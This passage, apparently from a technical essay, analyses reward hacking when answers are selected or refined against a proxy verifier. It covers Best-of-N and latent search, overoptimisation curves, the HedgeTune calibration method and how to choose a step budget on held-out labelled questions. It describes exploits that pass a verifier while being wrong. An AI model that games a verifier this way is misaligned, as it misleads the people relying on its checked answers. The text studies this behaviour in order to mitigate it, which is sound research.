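Suppose 40% of the answers in the lower half of the verifier's ranking are right, 80% of those between the 50th and 95th percentiles, and only 20% of those in the top 5%, where the exploits are concentrated. A single sample is right 57% of the time, and the highest-ranked of three is right 66% of the time. With ten samples, the highest-ranked answer comes from the top 5% in 40% of cases, and accuracy drops to 56%, slightly below that of a single sample.

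| Number of samples | 1 | 3 | 10 | 75 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% mostly wrong | 57.0% | 66.4% | 55.9% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, but 90% of the top 0.1% are right | 57.1% | 66.7% | 56.6% | 26.3% | 64.3% |

Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded true reward, *f* either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They predict that *f* rises and then falls when *r* increases at the lowest ranks and decreases at the highest. In the table's second row, accuracy rises, falls and rises again, which contradicts the general claim. Their proof applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with *n*.

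The curve *f* still can't change direction more often than *r* does. If the average true reward increases with the proxy up to some rank and decreases beyond it, adding samples either helps at first and then hurts, or hurts from the beginning. Without that condition, accuracy may recover after a fall or dip between two tested budgets even when it is higher at the larger one, so developers have to test the budgets they intend to use.

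The analysis doesn't carry over directly to latent optimisation, because it assumes that all samples come from the same distribution and that no two answers have the same score. Each update changes the distribution of the next answer, and True-or-False verdicts allow only two scores. For independent attempts at one question with such verdicts, the formulas given earlier imply that accuracy moves in one direction, towards the verifier's precision, as the number of attempts grows. The best number of attempts for that question is therefore either one or as many as possible.

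Limiting the number of attempts can raise average accuracy on a mixed benchmark even if accuracy on each individual question only rises or only falls with more attempts. Suppose every attempt is right half the time. On half of the questions, the verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On the other half, it makes the same mistake as the solver and passes 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Average accuracy rises from 50% with one attempt to 61.4% with four, then falls to 58.8% with eleven, because accuracy rises quickly on the questions with a good verifier and falls more slowly on the others.

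Researchers had observed the rise and fall long before this analysis. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For Best-of-N they described the gain in the gold score by

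*d* (α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was *d* (α − β log *d*). Both formulas describe generated text under learned reward models, and nobody has fitted corresponding constants for a latent search against a model's own verdicts.

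### HedgeTune and the labels it needs

If *f* has a single peak, its slope is zero there. Differentiating the formula for *f* gives the condition

∫ *r*(*u*) (1 + *n* ln *u*) *u*^(*n* − 1) d*u* = 0.

HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, solves this equation from data. It takes a set of answers that each have a proxy score and a true score, and converts the proxy scores to ranks. It then uses a standard method such as bisection to find the value of *n* that makes the estimated integral zero, and rounds the result. In the example with the mostly wrong top 5%, the solution is 3.4, which rounds to three.

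The same approach can tune λ in Soft Best-of-N, a gentler kind of selection that draws one of the *n* candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and a very large λ amounts to ordinary Best-of-N. The best λ is the one at which the true reward and the proxy score are uncorrelated among the selected answers, because raising the score further then brings no gain in true reward.

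Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, using a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among its highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, Soft Best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary Best-of-N, starting at around 50 samples. Theory predicts reward hacking at roughly that point, because the best of 50 samples comes from the top 5% in 92% of cases. They also trained small proxy models on a larger reward model's preferences and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. With some of these proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples increased, and a suitable setting avoided the fall. Where a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy's score.

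All of this needs true scores for the calibration set, and a frozen model that judges itself has none. Khalaf and colleagues suggest obtaining them once, from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge. The frozen model can't supply them itself. If it provided both the proxy score and the supposedly true score, the two would agree perfectly and *r* would rise up to the top rank. HedgeTune would then find no peak and would recommend as much optimisation as possible, however many false accepts resulted.

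HedgeTune can evaluate every *n* from a single set of samples because Best-of-N doesn't change what the model writes. Calibrating a latent search requires generating answers with the search at each number of updates, because the updates change the model's answers.

### Choosing a budget from a small labelled set

LTPO and LatentWeave already use labelled questions to choose their settings. Meng and colleagues selected theirs on a development set and kept them fixed for the tests. *Thinking on the Fly* tried combinations of settings on 200 held-out training questions for GSM8K and ASDiv-Aug. MATH-500 and the AIME sets have no training questions, so their settings came from GSM8K, with what the paper calls minimal adjustments. School-level word problems are a doubtful guide to competition problems, where the verifier or the confidence score may behave quite differently.

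Two hundred questions are also a small sample for comparing many settings. If exactly one of two settings gives the right answer on a tenth of the questions, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 2.2 points. Picking the best of dozens of settings will then favour lucky ones, which is the same winner's curse that arises when picking among answers.

A more careful procedure starts with a few hundred questions that have known answers and resemble the ones the system will face. Developers should set half of them aside. For GradCuit, they can run the other half with the stopping rule switched off, as in the audit described earlier, and use the saved answers to see what each budget from zero to ten updates would have produced. LTPO writes an answer only at the end, so it would have to write one from its best state at each budget tested. LatentWeave needs a separate run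 for each budget, because changing the number of updates to one segment changes all the later segments.

Step budgets should be compared question by question. If moving from three updates to ten corrects 11 of 300 answers and makes 7 others wrong, the net gain is 1.3 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.4. That gain isn't enough to justify the extra computation, and the smaller budget is the safer choice.

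Choosing a step budget by accuracy alone can still make it too large, because accuracy penalises a wrong answer that passes the verifier no more than it penalises giving no answer. If the system can decline to answer when nothing passes, developers can examine the answers that pass for the first time at each stage of the search.

| Stage of the search | Answers newly accepted | Of these, right | Share right |
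|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 180 | 153 | 85% |
| Updates 1–2 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Updates 3–5 | 24 | 9 | 38% |
| Updates 6–10 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Never accepted | 30 | – | – |

With the full ten updates, the system answers 196 of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 183 if it stops after two. But the last eight updates also add 27 wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *c* times as much as a right one is worth, a further stage pays only when the share of right answers among those it adds exceeds

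*c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the share must exceed 50%, and the search should stop after two updates. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the share must exceed 80%, and only the first answers qualify.

Later stages contain few questions, so their shares are uncertain. With 9 right answers out of 24, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 57%. Combining the last two stages gives 13 out of 40, with an interval of 20% to 48%, which rules out a share above half. If the set contains both easy and hard questions, developers should repeat the calculation for each group, since a stage that is worth running on easy questions may not be worth running on hard ones.

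The developers then measure the chosen budget's accuracy and false-accept rate on the questions set aside at the beginning, and report those figures. The figures from the first half are likely to be too favourable, because the developers picked the budget that looked best on it. The comparison should also include a budget of zero, in which the verifier only decides whether to show the model's first answer.
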